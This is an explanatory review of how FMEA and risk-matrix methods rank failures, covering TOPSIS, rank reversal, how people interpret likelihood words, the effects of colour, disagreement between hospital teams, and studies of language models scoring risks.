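Δmin and Δmax are the smallest and largest gaps anywhere on the worksheet. The constant ζ, usually 0.5, controls how quickly the coefficient falls as the gap grows. A failure's closeness to the reference is the average of its three coefficients. If the reference is harmless, the failure least close to it is the most urgent.

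Suppose the customer-service agent has a third failure, quoting out-of-date delivery times, with scores of 3, 7 and 5. The dangerous medical advice scores 9, 2 and 5, so its gaps from the harmless series are 8, 1 and 4. Across all three failures, the smallest gap is 1 and the largest is 8. The coefficients for the medical advice are therefore 5/12, 5/5 and 5/8, which average 0.681.

An analyst could just as well measure how close each failure's scores are to the worst possible scores (10, 10, 10) and rank the closest failure first. The table shows both versions.

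| Failure | RPN | Closeness to 1, 1, 1 | Closeness to 10, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record to the wrong person | 120 | 0.632 (first) | 0.560 (third) |
| Wrong delivery time | 105 | 0.653 (second) | 0.575 (second) |
| Dangerous medical advice | 90 | 0.681 (third) | 0.657 (first) |

The first version agrees with the RPN's ranking and the second reverses it. The formula gives a higher score to a very close match on one factor than to a moderate match on all three. The medical advice therefore looks close to harmless because it is rare, and also close to the worst case because it is severe. The mathematics does not determine which reference is right.

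### TOPSIS on the same three failures

TOPSIS, the "technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution", uses both ends of the scale. Aleksić and colleagues found it in 20 of their 68 papers, more than any other ranking method. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of squares in its column. The three severity scores are 9, 6 and 3, so the divisor is √126, or 11.2, and the scaled scores are 0.80, 0.53 and 0.27.
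2. Multiply each column by its weight.
3. Build a worst case from the highest value in each column and a best case from the lowest.
4. Measure each failure's straight-line distance from both cases, and divide its distance from the best case by the sum of the two. A result near 1 means that the failure is close to the worst case and urgent.

If severity counts for half and the other factors for a quarter each, the medical advice is 0.14 from the worst case and 0.27 from the best. Its score is 0.27 ÷ (0.14 + 0.27) = 0.66.

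| Failure | RPN | TOPSIS, equal weights | TOPSIS, severity counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record to the wrong person | 120 | 0.54 (first) | 0.52 (second) |
| Wrong delivery time | 105 | 0.52 (second) | 0.35 (third) |
| Dangerous medical advice | 90 | 0.49 (third) | 0.66 (first) |

With equal weights, TOPSIS gives the same order as the RPN. With more weight on severity, the medical advice moves from last place to first and the delivery times drop to the bottom. A company that cares most about serious harm may well prefer this order, but the improvement comes from the weights the company chose.

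Some researchers try to avoid that choice by calculating weights from the scores. *An integrative approach to medical laboratory equipment risk management* uses entropy weights, which are larger for factors on which the listed items differ more. Aleksić and colleagues class such weights as objective, but a factor can be important even if its scores vary little. If every failure on a worksheet could kill someone, all the severity scores would be 10 and severity would get a weight of zero.

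### How a trivial failure can reorder the others

Unlike the RPN, TOPSIS can also change the order of existing failures when a new one is added. Suppose the company adds a fourth failure, in which the agent leaves an extra blank line in its replies. This has no effect, happens constantly and is always noticed, so it scores 1, 10 and 1 and has an RPN of 10. With equal weights, the TOPSIS results become 0.59 for the medical advice, 0.57 for the misdirected record, 0.53 for the delivery times and 0.41 for the blank line. The medical advice moves from third place to first, although its own scores have not changed.

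This is option-dependent ranking, which also affects the Borda count in MITRE's Risk Matrix. It happens here because the blank line creates a new best case, lowering the minimum severity on the list from 3 to 1 and the minimum detection score from 4 to 1. The medical advice is now much further from the best case, but its distance from the worst case hardly changes.

*TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the problem to the scaling step and to taking the best and worst cases from the list. One remedy is to fix the scaling and the two cases in advance, which is easy in FMEA because the scales already run from 1 to 10. With fixed scaling, a best case of 1, 1, 1 and a worst case of 10, 10, 10, the medical advice scores 0.487, the delivery times 0.451 and the record 0.446. These scores no longer depend on what else is on the list, but they produce yet another order, even though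 the weights are equal.

*Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) reports that some type of rank reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria method. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) discusses the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), in which people compare items two at a time. In one example, A, B and C have priorities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Replacing C with something clearly worse changes the priorities of A and B to 0.40 and 0.50, so B overtakes A. Adding a near-copy of an existing option can have the same effect, which matters in FMEA because teams often split one failure into several similar lines. The danger is smaller when a team uses AHP only to weight severity, occurrence and detection, since adding a failure leaves those three factors unchanged.

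### Franceschini and Galetto's method

Franceschini and Galetto avoided most of these calculations by using only the order of the scores. Their method, published in 2001, gives each factor an importance from 1 to 10 and each failure a "risk priority code". To find the code, the team first reverses each importance, so that 10 becomes 1, 9 becomes 2 and so on. For each factor, it then takes the higher of the reversed importance and the failure's score. The lowest of the three results is the code.

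When all three factors have an importance of 10, the code is the failure's lowest score. If two failures tie for first place, the one with more scores above the shared code ranks first. Franceschini and Galetto ranked the four failures in the cooling fan worksheet, the source of the earlier relabelling example, under four sets of importance levels.

| Failure | S, O, D | RPN | Importance 10, 10, 10 | 10, 8, 6 | 10, 5, 1 | 1, 5, 10 |
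|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan vibrates | 5, 5, 4 | 100 | 4 (first) | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Motor burns out | 5, 2, 5 | 50 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 (first) |
| Motor sits crookedly in its housing | 7, 2, 3 | 42 | 2 | 3 | 6 (first) | 3 |
| Motor fitted at the wrong angle | 6, 6, 3 | 108 | 3 | 5 (first) | 6 | 3 |

Each of the four failures ranks first under one set of importance levels. The method is flexible, but whoever chooses the importance levels has great influence over the result. Even when the levels are equal, the vibrating fan, despite its lower RPN, ranks above the wrongly fitted motor.

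Using the lowest score can also rank a deadly failure below a trivial one. The deadly failure from the earlier examples, with scores of 10, 10 and 1, gets a code of only 1, while a trivial, rare and easily caught failure with scores of 2, 2 and 2 gets a code of 2. The AP table ranks them the other way round. Franceschini and Galetto offer another formula that ranks a failure highly if it has a high score on an important factor. When all factors are equally important, this formula takes the highest score, so a harmless failure that nobody can detect ranks level with a deadly one.

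The method also requires the levels of the three scales to match, not just an ordering within each scale. Otherwise, a severity of 5 can't be meaningfully compared with a detection score of 4. Franceschini and Galetto make this assumption even though they criticize the RPN for it.

Adding a failure to the list cannot change another failure's code, so the main formula avoids option-dependent ranking. The tie-break can still cause it below first place, because as written it counts scores above the leading failure's code. In the equal-importance column, the burnt-out motor and the crooked motor tie at 2. The leading code is 4, and the burnt-out motor ranks higher because it has two scores above 4 while the crooked motor has one. If a new failure with scores of 5, 5 and 5 took the lead, only the crooked motor would have a score above the leading code, and the order would reverse. Counting scores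 above the tied failures' own code would prevent this.

### Agreement between formulas is not validation

Researchers could test whether any of these methods sets better priorities by ranking the failures on an old worksheet and comparing each ranking with later accidents, repairs or warranty claims. Most papers have no such data, so researchers often check for agreement with earlier methods instead. *Managing uncertainty of expert's assessment in FMEA with the belief divergence measure* compares its method's ranking with those in four earlier papers to verify its "correctness". All the methods put the same failure first. That is reassuring about the calculations, but every method started from expert scores, so they could all be wrong if the experts misjudged a failure.

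The same pattern appears in recent work. Aghazadeh Ardebili, Sadeghpour Roshany and colleagues (2025) applied a hybrid fuzzy method to a clutch and compared the results with those of TOPSIS and VIKOR, another method based on distance from an ideal. The full title of the published version, *Enhancing risk-based engineering design* (2026), includes the phrase "empirical validation". The case study shows that engineers can apply the method to a real clutch, but comparing its ranking with two others cannot show that it predicts which parts will fail or how much harm the failures will cause.

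Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. When a new formula moves a failure from third place to first, its inventors can present the change as a correction, but without data on outcomes or reliable estimates of expected cost, they can't rule out a mistake. Aleksić and colleagues acknowledge that different methods can give inconsistent results and recommend combining two or more. This might reduce the influence of one odd formula, but it cannot correct an error that the methods share. The reviewers also admit that practitioners find the calculations very difficult to understand, and they call for user-friendly software. Software would save work, but it might also make teams more willing to accept a ranking that none of their members can explain.

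### What the new methods gain

The clearest gain is that a company can state which factors matter most, which the ordinary RPN does not allow. Raising each score to a power before multiplying is a simpler option than TOPSIS, and Aleksić and colleagues describe a fuzzy version. A quarter of the papers in the same review add factors to severity, occurrence and detection, commonly cost, or divide these three into parts.

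Some methods account for how failures affect one another, which a worksheet of separate RPNs leaves out. Liu describes several based on DEMATEL, a technique in which experts judge how strongly each item influences the others. A modest fault that causes several serious ones can then rank higher.

Most of the new formulas also produce fewer ties, but this doesn't require fuzzy logic. Ciani and colleagues examine a formula that raises 3 to the power of each score and adds the results. With equal weights, it gives 220 different values instead of the RPN's 120, and no more than six combinations share a value. The remaining ties are between combinations with the same three scores in a different order, so a severity of 10 with a detection score of 1 still counts the same as a severity of 1 with a detection score of 10. Another formula multiplies occurrence by detection and by *e* (about 2.7) to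 the power of severity. It gives about 420 values and makes each point of severity count heavily.

Fewer ties are useful only if the differences between scores reflect real differences in risk. *Identifying Root Causes of Important Service Failures across Medical Examination Processes* applies grey relational analysis to 32 pairs of hospital failures and causes. All their average scores for severity, occurrence and detection lie between 3.34 and 3.85. A formula can rank such close scores, but a slightly different group of experts might have produced a different ranking.

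Recording disagreement between experts would help to show how far to trust such small differences, but fuzzy methods do not necessarily do this. Akdamar, Elidolu and colleagues note in *Entropy-based borda extended weighted expert FMEA approach* that fuzzy FMEA still combines the experts' scores and so loses information, much as ordinary averaging does. In Maisano and colleagues' more direct approach, each expert ranks the failures separately on severity, occurrence and detection, and may leave out any that they cannot judge. A statistical model then estimates each failure's value and standard deviation on each factor, and carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking. If two failures differ by much less than that uncertainty, a manager can treat them as tied and decide between them on other grounds, such as which is cheaper to fix.

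## Experiments on how people read likelihood words and coloured grids

Every method so far, from the simplest matrix to TOPSIS, starts from ratings that people have chosen, often by matching a hazard to a word such as "unlikely" or "remote". Two people can choose the same word and mean very different likelihoods by it.

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered by accident that colleagues who had agreed on a likelihood phrase meant very different odds by it. As Kent (1964) recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*, US intelligence agencies wrote in March 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked what odds they had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues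 who had approved the wording with him, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table of five phrases and their odds. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take 10 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the table gave language a precision it didn't have, and the table never became an agency-wide standard. The NHS template uses "possible" as the middle of five likelihood levels, which is the kind of use Kent wanted to prevent.

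A CIA survey asked analysts and policy officers what odds they attached to such expressions.

| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, policy officers | Share agreeing within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some slight chance | 10% | 10% | 77% and 79% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20% | 80% and 79% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 53% and 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 70% | 49% and 55% |

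Officers agree fairly well on "unlikely", but agreement here means answering within ten points of 20%, which allows anything from 10% to 30%. Two officers who count as agreeing could differ threefold in the quantitative risk they have in mind.

### What "unlikely" means in different standards

A likelihood word can be vague even to one person. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) ran two experiments on words like "doubtful" and "likely". People made paired comparisons, from which the researchers worked out a curve showing how well each probability fitted a word. Fuzzy FMEA analysts draw this kind of curve by judgement. Research of this kind finds that most words fit a wide range of probabilities. Someone may accept "unlikely" for 10%, 20% and 30%, but think it suits one of them best.

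Organizations have tried to fix the meanings of likelihood words by defining them, but their definitions differ. The table below compares Kent's figures with those of the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), the US intelligence standard ICD 203, a UK Ministry of Defence scale reprinted in the magazine Foreknowledge (2012), and MIL-STD-882C.

| Scale | Word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | unlikely | about 25% |
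| ICD 203 | unlikely | 20% to 45% |
| IPCC | unlikely | below 33% |
| UK Ministry of Defence | unlikely or improbable | below 10% |
| MIL-STD-882C | remote | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million |
| MIL-STD-882C | improbable | below 1 in a million |

An event with a 25% chance is "unlikely" on the first three scales but above the range for that word on the Ministry of Defence's. The military safety standard, MIL-STD-882C, is even further from ordinary English. Kent remarked that people say "remotely possible" for odds below about 5%, which is 50 times the standard's upper limit for "remote". The standard's "probable" covers probabilities only up to 10%, whereas Kent put the word at about 75%. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), a study of 18 expressions, found that "probable" and "likely" mean the same thing to readers. The comparison with the standard is rough because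 the military figures cover an item's whole life, but an engineer who took "probable" in its everyday sense would still overestimate the probability by a factor of at least seven.

People also give different answers depending on how researchers ask. When the CIA's respondents put a number on "unlikely", they mostly chose 20%. But in experiments by Karl Teigen and colleagues, described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people most often linked "unlikely" and "improbable" to outcomes that never occur. An "improbable" exam grade, for instance, was one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. This could be dangerous in risk registers, where an assessor may write "unlikely" to warn that something could happen, and a manager may take it to mean that it won't.

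### Readers of the climate reports

The IPCC defines its likelihood words in a table and uses them throughout its reports, much as a company might define the rows of a matrix in an appendix. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the words as the panel intends. The researchers recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the scientists had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

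One group saw only the words, and another could open the panel's table at any time by clicking a button. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence, with one group seeing the panel's ranges and the other seeing narrower ones.

Having the table available made little difference. The panel defines "very likely" as above 90%, but only 3% of readers without the table and 6% of those with it gave a range entirely above 90%. The next table therefore combines these two groups and compares them with the two that saw numbers in the text.

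| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only in the text | Median estimate, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the extreme terms as closer to the middle of the probability scale. When the text gave no numbers, their median estimate for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely", and more than three times the official maximum. A quarter of all participants put "very likely" below 70%.

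The wording of the sentences may explain part of the result for the negative terms. The researchers had rewritten some sentences to get enough examples, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" became double negatives, such as one saying that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" would give a high probability. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so this can't be the whole explanation.

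Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, states that the pull towards the middle also occurred in all 25 samples of a much larger survey, which had almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages.

### Printing the number beside the word

Adding numbers to the text raised the share of best estimates inside the official range from 47% to 59% in the Illinois experiment and from 27% to 40% in the multinational survey. In the survey, the share for "very unlikely" doubled, from 16% to 32%. Even with the numbers, most estimates in the survey fell outside the official range.

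Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, got better results with the ICD 203 scale. They gave 924 volunteers eight statements from US intelligence reports and measured how much each person's probability range overlapped with the official one. If the official range is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

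| How readers could find the definition | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| No definition | 32% |
| Link to a table | 39% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the word | 40% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% |

The link had little effect partly because only 47% of people opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight statements. Even among people who used it, the overlap was only 44%. If a company defines its likelihood levels on a separate sheet, many readers will probably never look at it.

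The choice of scale probably explains some of the difference between the two sets of results. The IPCC's categories overlap, so a 5% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", while ICD 203's do not. The IPCC's extreme categories are also narrower than ordinary usage. Budescu and other colleagues worked out new ranges from what American respondents meant by the words in daily life, then checked them against answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of those answers fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Low agreement can therefore result from odd definitions in the scale as well as from careless reading.

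Safety engineers can't make much use of that remedy. In ordinary English, "very unlikely" still covers chances of 5% or 10%, and engineers need several levels below 1 in 1,000. They have to give ordinary words new meanings, as MIL-STD-882C does, or rely on numbers. Dropping the words seems to do no harm. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people on a NATO scale, in which numerical ranges alone and ranges with words both produced better agreement than words alone.

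When a likelihood word appears with a number, their order matters. In a study that the European guidance describes, people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to pick outcomes at or beyond the end of the range, as they did with "unlikely" alone. When they read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one.

People who write risk assessments often resist numbers because they fear false precision. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit added a figure out of ten to each verbal judgement. According to Alan Barnes, who ran the trial, staff objected at first but got used to it, and paid more attention to their judgements. Wintle and colleagues cite this as evidence that organizations can overcome the resistance. It is one manager's account of one unit, so it shows little more than that the practice is workable.

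### Why severity changes the reading of likelihood

A matrix treats likelihood and severity as separate, but readers do not fully separate them. Wintle and colleagues note that people interpret the same likelihood word differently for an infection and for a death. There are at least two reasons for this, and they work in opposite directions.

Readers interpret a likelihood word partly by how common they know the event to be. Deaths are rarer than infections, so "likely" suggests a smaller number for a death. A likelihood word can also serve as a warning. Someone who calls a fatal accident "quite possible" may be trying to make others take it seriously. A reader who senses the alarm may raise the estimate, while one who suspects exaggeration may lower it. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag found that writers and readers interpret likelihood words differently and that the difference varies with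 the severity of the event. They suspected that this leads the public to underestimate the probabilities in climate reports.

Either effect distorts comparisons between the severity columns of a matrix. Suppose a team rates two failures of its customer-service agent "unlikely", but means a 2% chance of poisoning a customer and a 20% chance of giving a wrong delivery time. Both failures go in the same row, although the wrong delivery time is ten times as probable. Multiplying the row number by the severity score then overstates the risk of the poisoning relative to that of the wrong delivery time.

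Vaguely defined events have a similar effect. In the Illinois experiment, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about sea level rising by a stated number of metres. This also supports NPSA's rule of defining the harm before scoring it, though the two sentences differed in other ways too.

### Unequal steps on the UK risk register

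The UK government's National Risk Register places hazards such as floods and pandemics on a five-by-five matrix. Its likelihood categories run from below 0.2% to above 25%. Each covers probabilities five times as high as the one before, but the 2017 edition numbered them 1 to 5, which hides how much the change in probability differs from row to row. Cutting one hazard's likelihood from 20% to 4% removes 16 percentage points, while cutting another's from 0.8% to 0.16% removes less than one, yet both hazards move down a single row.

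Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomized online trials with members of the British public to see whether readers allow for the size of the steps between levels. They told participants that each level on either axis was five times the one below, then asked about two imaginary flood risks.

The first trial had 1,426 participants. Each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text with the same information. On eight basic questions, such as which risk was more likely, all four groups averaged between 6.5 and 6.8 correct answers. On 18 harder questions, which required them to compare the sizes of risks or of reductions, they averaged between 7.2 and 7.8. Guessing would have given about 5, since six questions offered six answers each and the other twelve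 offered three. Only the logarithmic-matrix group scored significantly higher than the text group, by about half a point.

The second trial, with 1,273 participants, also varied the labels. Half of them saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and the rest saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers also compared a separate key with one written along the axes or into the text. The table gives the average scores out of 18.

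| Format | 1 to 5, separate key | 1 to 5, key built in | 1 to 625, separate key | 1 to 625, key built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.6 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Logarithmic matrix | 7.4 | 8.4 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Text | 7.2 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 9.2 |

The new labels raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could almost read the answers off the new labels, but the benefit remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out. The grid itself mattered much less. People did about as well with a paragraph of text, the 1-to-625 labels and a separate key as with the best matrix, and far better than with a standard matrix numbered 1 to 5.

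Even the best group got only about 60% of the answers right. The register's severity levels are ordinal, and the fivefold steps between them held in the trial because the researchers defined them that way. A company that printed 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 beside labels such as "minor" and "catastrophic" without evidence for those ratios would give readers false precision. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think vague words are worse.

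Participants also had to choose between lowering a flood's likelihood by one level and lowering its severity by one level, at the same cost. Each option divides the quantitative risk by five, so neither is better by that measure. People chose to reduce severity about 55% of the time, whichever format they saw. This slight preference could reflect a reasonable dislike of disasters.

### What colour does to decisions

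Colour adds borders that the underlying risks don't have. On the NHS template, a hazard of severity 4 that drops from likelihood 4 to likelihood 3 goes from "extreme" to "high". A hazard of severity 5 that drops from likelihood 5 to likelihood 4 stays "extreme". If each likelihood level multiplies the probability by the same factor, the second improvement removes more quantitative risk, but only the first changes the hazard's colour.

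Proto and colleagues tested whether the borders between colours influence people's choices. Sutherland and Protopopescu summarize the results in *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre at Cambridge. Participants tended to prefer improvements that moved a risk from one colour to another, and the most numerate people were the most likely to do so. This is a concern because numerate people are also the most likely to use matrices at work. The researchers advise leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform rather than persuade. The leaflet is evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

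The bias seems to come more from the borders than from red itself. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour, found mixed results for judgement and risk-taking, with many tests showing no effect. Shading may matter more. In an earlier experiment, people underestimated wildfire risk on maps that used transparency to show risk levels. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025), a follow-up, reports evidence that viewers take darker colours to mean more risk. A designer who replaces red, yellow and green with shades of grey would therefore still influence the reader, but gradual shading would avoid sharp borders.

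### How language models read the same words

If a company uses a language model to draft its risk register, the model's use of likelihood words also matters. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 commercial and open models on 11 expressions and compared their answers with figures pooled from 20 studies of people. One version of the test required only a single number, and the other also required an explanation.

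The models disagreed most about "possible", a word Kent did not want to assign odds to. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent across attempts but increased the disagreement between models. A company that gets the same number each time it tests one model could therefore be reassured without good reason, since another model might just as consistently give a different number.

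The researchers also checked whether models could translate words into numbers and back. Most did so coherently, but for a few the match was no better than chance. If one of those models drafted a risk register, a reader could infer very little about an event's probability from the word "unlikely".

These tests used words on their own. In a real risk register, the company can put its definitions in the prompt, but the experiment does not show how closely a model would follow them. It is safer to ask the model for a probability and have ordinary software look up the category. This removes the ambiguity of the word, though the probability may still be wrong.

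### Whether trained staff would do better

Most of these experiments tested students, volunteers and members of the public, who read other people's judgements and had nothing at stake. A safety engineer both assigns and reads ratings, usually with colleagues, and often uses the same matrix for years.

The limited evidence on professionals is discouraging. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters, who learn to attach set numbers to set phrases, varied as much as other people in their interpretations when the context changed. Experts also have trouble with unequal steps. Sutherland and colleagues mention a survey in which 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs.

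More than a quarter of the participants in their trials had used a risk matrix, but only 70 out of 2,699 used one often. Among the 369 people in the second trial with any experience, the 1-to-625 labels raised the average score on the harder questions from 7.9 to 9.9 but lowered the average on six basic questions from 4.8 to 4.3, perhaps because these people were used to the old labels. If a company changed its labels, its staff might therefore make more basic mistakes in reading the matrix until they adjusted.

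Training and discussion could still give a team a shared meaning for "remote" that a survey of strangers would not detect. Testing this would require comparing how such teams rate real hazards. But working together does not guarantee a shared meaning. The Yugoslavia estimate was the 29th that Kent's office had issued, and its board had been approving such wording for five months before anyone asked what the words meant.

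## How far scorers and organizations agree

Colleagues who attach different probabilities to "remote" may rate the same hazard differently even if they know the same facts. Organizations also draw their grids differently, so two people who agree completely about a hazard may still report it in different colours. Training might help people rate hazards more consistently, but it wouldn't make one company's grid match another's.

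### Ratings that stay apart after discussion

In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) studied how people rate the hazards of public leisure, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute this to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state. For example, someone who thinks children should climb trees and someone who thinks a park must prevent every fall might rate the same tree differently, even if they expect the same number of falls.

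Agreement is probably hard to reach on leisure risks, because people differ on how much danger a pleasure is worth. Ball and Watt limit their conclusion to this setting, where they think matrices may give an "artificial and even untrustworthy picture" of which hazards matter most. One might expect closer agreement among hospital staff who follow the same guidelines and want the same outcome for their patients.

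### Two hospital teams and the same two antibiotics

Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, tested how far teams agree by having two of them carry out the same FMEA in parallel. They analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is too high. Each team had seven staff from two London teaching hospitals under the same management, including at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse. Both teams had the same guidelines, ground rules and ten-point scales, and the same first and last steps for the process. Each met four times for 90 minutes and agreed its scores by consensus.

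Each team listed 50 failures. Only 17 appeared on both lists, and none of those had the same RPN.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total RPN, all 50 failures | 3,589 | 11,585 |
| Total RPN, 17 shared failures | 1,165 | 4,518 |
| Highest RPN | 168 | 576 |
| Shared failures with an RPN above 125 | 1 | 16 |

If the hospitals had used the threshold of 125 from ASQ's example, one team would have had to act on only one of the failures both teams identified, and the other on nearly all of them. No failure appeared in both teams' five highest-scoring. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, reports that one team recommended 26 remedies and the other 39, with only nine in common.

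Some of the differences reflect each team's membership. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Team 2 had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review twice.

Shebl compared the two teams' scores for the shared failures using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the teams in the share of failures scored at or below any given value. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. It was 0.028 for severity, 0.010 for detection and 0.001 for the RPN, all below the usual limit of 0.05. For occurrence it was 0.069, so that difference could more easily be due to chance.

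This test does not account for which failure received which score. If one team's RPNs were all double the other's, the test could show a large difference even though both teams ranked the failures identically. The teams' RPNs for the 17 shared failures have a rank correlation of about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Leaving out one loosely matched failure raises it to almost 0.6. Both teams put giving a dose at the wrong time and giving it at the wrong rate among their three worst shared failures. They therefore agreed better on the order than the totals suggest, but not well enough for one team's list to replace the other's.

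A comparison of two teams on one topic can't show how much hospital teams vary in general. None of the members had taken part in an FMEA before, and more experienced teams might agree better. Few organizations will run a second FMEA just to compare the scores, because each one takes so much staff time. Each team's meetings took 42 hours of staff time, and Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a typical hospital FMEA.

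### What a consensus score hides

*Failure Mode and Effects Analysis: an empirical analysis of failure mode scoring procedures* (Ashley and Armitage, 2010) found that individual scores also varied considerably within teams, and that different scoring procedures produced different priorities. Ashley and Armitage still thought consensus might be the best procedure, because members have to explain their scores and can learn from one another.

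The final worksheet usually doesn't show where scorers disagreed. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure independently, then settled their differences in discussion with the team. They did not formally record those differences. The team examined failures with an RPN of 100 or more in greater detail. As with the action priority table, a one-point disagreement could determine whether a failure reached that threshold.

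Agreement within each team doesn't make scores comparable between teams. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* describes a radiotherapy course in which separate groups analysed treatments for different parts of the body, and it warns against comparing their RPNs directly. A company makes this comparison when it merges several departments' worksheets into one list and sorts it by RPN.

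### Which team was right?

When two teams score the same failure on the same scales and get RPNs of 100 and 576, at least one team is wrong about the failure's severity, frequency or detection, but the comparison doesn't show which team.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* checks the two antibiotic FMEAs against three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Only 22 reports met the criteria, and nine of them described failures that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, so both teams were wrong to leave them out.

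The other 13 reports described failures that the teams had identified. The teams generally gave these failures severity scores between 5 and 7, whereas the staff who reported them recorded no harm or minor harm. The teams also expected most of the failures to occur at least once a month, while the reporters mostly expected them about once a year. This seems to favour the team with the lower scores, but incident reports are better for finding failures missing from an FMEA than for deciding the right score for a listed one. Staff don't report every error, and a report describes what happened to one patient, whereas an FMEA covers what could happen to the next.

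*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares an expert ranking of risks in language-model applications with a large collection of incidents. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads, ranked first with the experts but 12th in the incidents, with a plausible range from 4th to 18th. Misinformation ranked 13th with the experts and 2nd in the incidents. The experts may have misjudged these risks, but incident records also over-represent harms that people notice and report.

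### Language models as scorers

A language model can fill in an FMEA worksheet in minutes, so a second analysis no longer needs another 42 hours of staff time. *AI-driven FMEA* (2025) reports significant gains in speed, accuracy and reliability over traditional methods. However, the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent severity, occurrence and detection scores among the limitations of language models and says that people need to check them.

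Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, used four large language models to look for possible failures in a system that plans radiotherapy automatically. The models proposed 190 failures. After removing duplicates and irrelevant suggestions, the team had 79 that its earlier analyses had missed. The models scored each failure, and the experts then agreed on their own scores without reviewing the models' scores.

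| Average score | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models' average RPN was three times the experts', mainly because the models rated the failures as more severe and harder to catch. The method explains part of the gap, because team members wrote their own prompts and, when several models proposed the same failure, the team kept the version with the highest RPN. The experts may also have been too optimistic, since the cancer centre that ran the study had developed the planning system.

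In computer security, large language models rated risk lower than professionals did, though the models weren't necessarily wrong. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked five models and 50 professionals to rate the risk in 18 descriptions of a company's security practices from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the professionals' averaged 3.60. The two groups' average ratings across the descriptions had a correlation of 0.81, so the models generally gave higher ratings to descriptions that the professionals also rated higher.

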